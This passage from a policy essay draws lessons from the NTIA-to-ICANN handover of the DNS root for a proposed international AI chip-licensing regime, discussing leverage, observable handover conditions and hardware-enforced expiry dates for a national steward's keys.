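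NTIA had never refused a root change, so the manager of .se would have noticed little difference the day after NTIA gave up its role. The steward of an AI regime would routinely refuse licences. A handover could immediately change who was allowed to train a model, and everyone who had benefited from the steward's refusals would have a reason to oppose it. The new operator could at least practise by issuing decisions without legal effect while the old steward's decisions still counted. Outsiders could compare the two sets of decisions, much as ICANN and Verisign compared root files for 90 days. ICANN and Verisign only had to check that the files were identical, but the outsiders would also have to judge which licensing decision was better.

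NTIA had leverage over ICANN because it could keep its role until ICANN accepted the accountability reforms. It could wait because it had options to extend the contract for up to three years beyond September 2016, according to Digital Watch's *IANA transition and ICANN accountability*.

*The Internet and ICANN Accountability* (2014), an opinion piece in the conservative *Daily Signal*, warned that this leverage would weaken "dramatically" after the handover and that the drafters would postpone the harder reforms. The prediction was partly right, since ICANN had still not set up its standing panel of arbitrators six years after the handover.

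This fourth condition is the easiest to reproduce. A steward could refuse to give up its key until the new operator had working arbitration, open logs and independent inspectors. But other governments would also need leverage over the steward, in case it used unfinished reforms as an excuse to keep the key. Before 2014 they could threaten to move internet governance to the United Nations. In an AI regime they could threaten to stop buying the chips, but only countries with another supplier could make that threat seriously.

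### A steward with an expiry date

A fixed handover date, with conditions published in advance, might overcome some of a country's reluctance to give up control of the keys. This idea comes from the IANA record, not the flexHEG reports. One country would hold the keys at first and have to pass them to a joint body by, say, the end of the fifth year. Other states would know from the start when that country's control was due to end and what the joint body had to achieve.

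A handover date in a contract or statute would be a weak promise. NTIA extended its own contract by a year, and in the final months before the handover senators considered a further extension, according to CircleID's *IANA Transition Needs Clear Benchmarks and Safety Valves* (2016). A future Congress could repeal the date, and it would have stronger reasons to keep control of AI chips than Congress had to keep control of the DNS root.

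The manufacturer could make the promise firmer by building the handover date into the chip, so that the steward's key stopped working on that day and the joint body's keys took over. The date would have to be in a circuit that no firmware update could alter. Otherwise, the steward could sign an update to postpone it. The chip would also need a clock that its owner could not turn back.

If nobody can change the date and the joint body is not ready, the chips could lock, run without rules or fall back to a baseline ruleset. A baseline would again do the least harm, provided the chips could support one. Companies training new models would have to wait, which would put pressure on all sides to finish the work.

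NTIA set the conditions for ending its own stewardship and then decided whether ICANN had met them. This was tolerable because NTIA wanted to leave, but a steward that wanted to stay could always claim that a condition had not been met. Conditions for an AI handover should therefore be events that outsiders can observe. For example, the joint body might have to complete eight signing ceremonies or settle a set number of trial disputes. Several governments, or inspectors they jointly appointed, would then confirm that it had done so.

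These safeguards do not solve the problem of the first five years. China objected to suspected backdoors in an American chip before any law required them, so it is unlikely to let an American steward openly hold the keys to its most important computing until a distant deadline. A temporary national steward is more plausible among allies that already buy the same chips and trust the steward not to shut them down.
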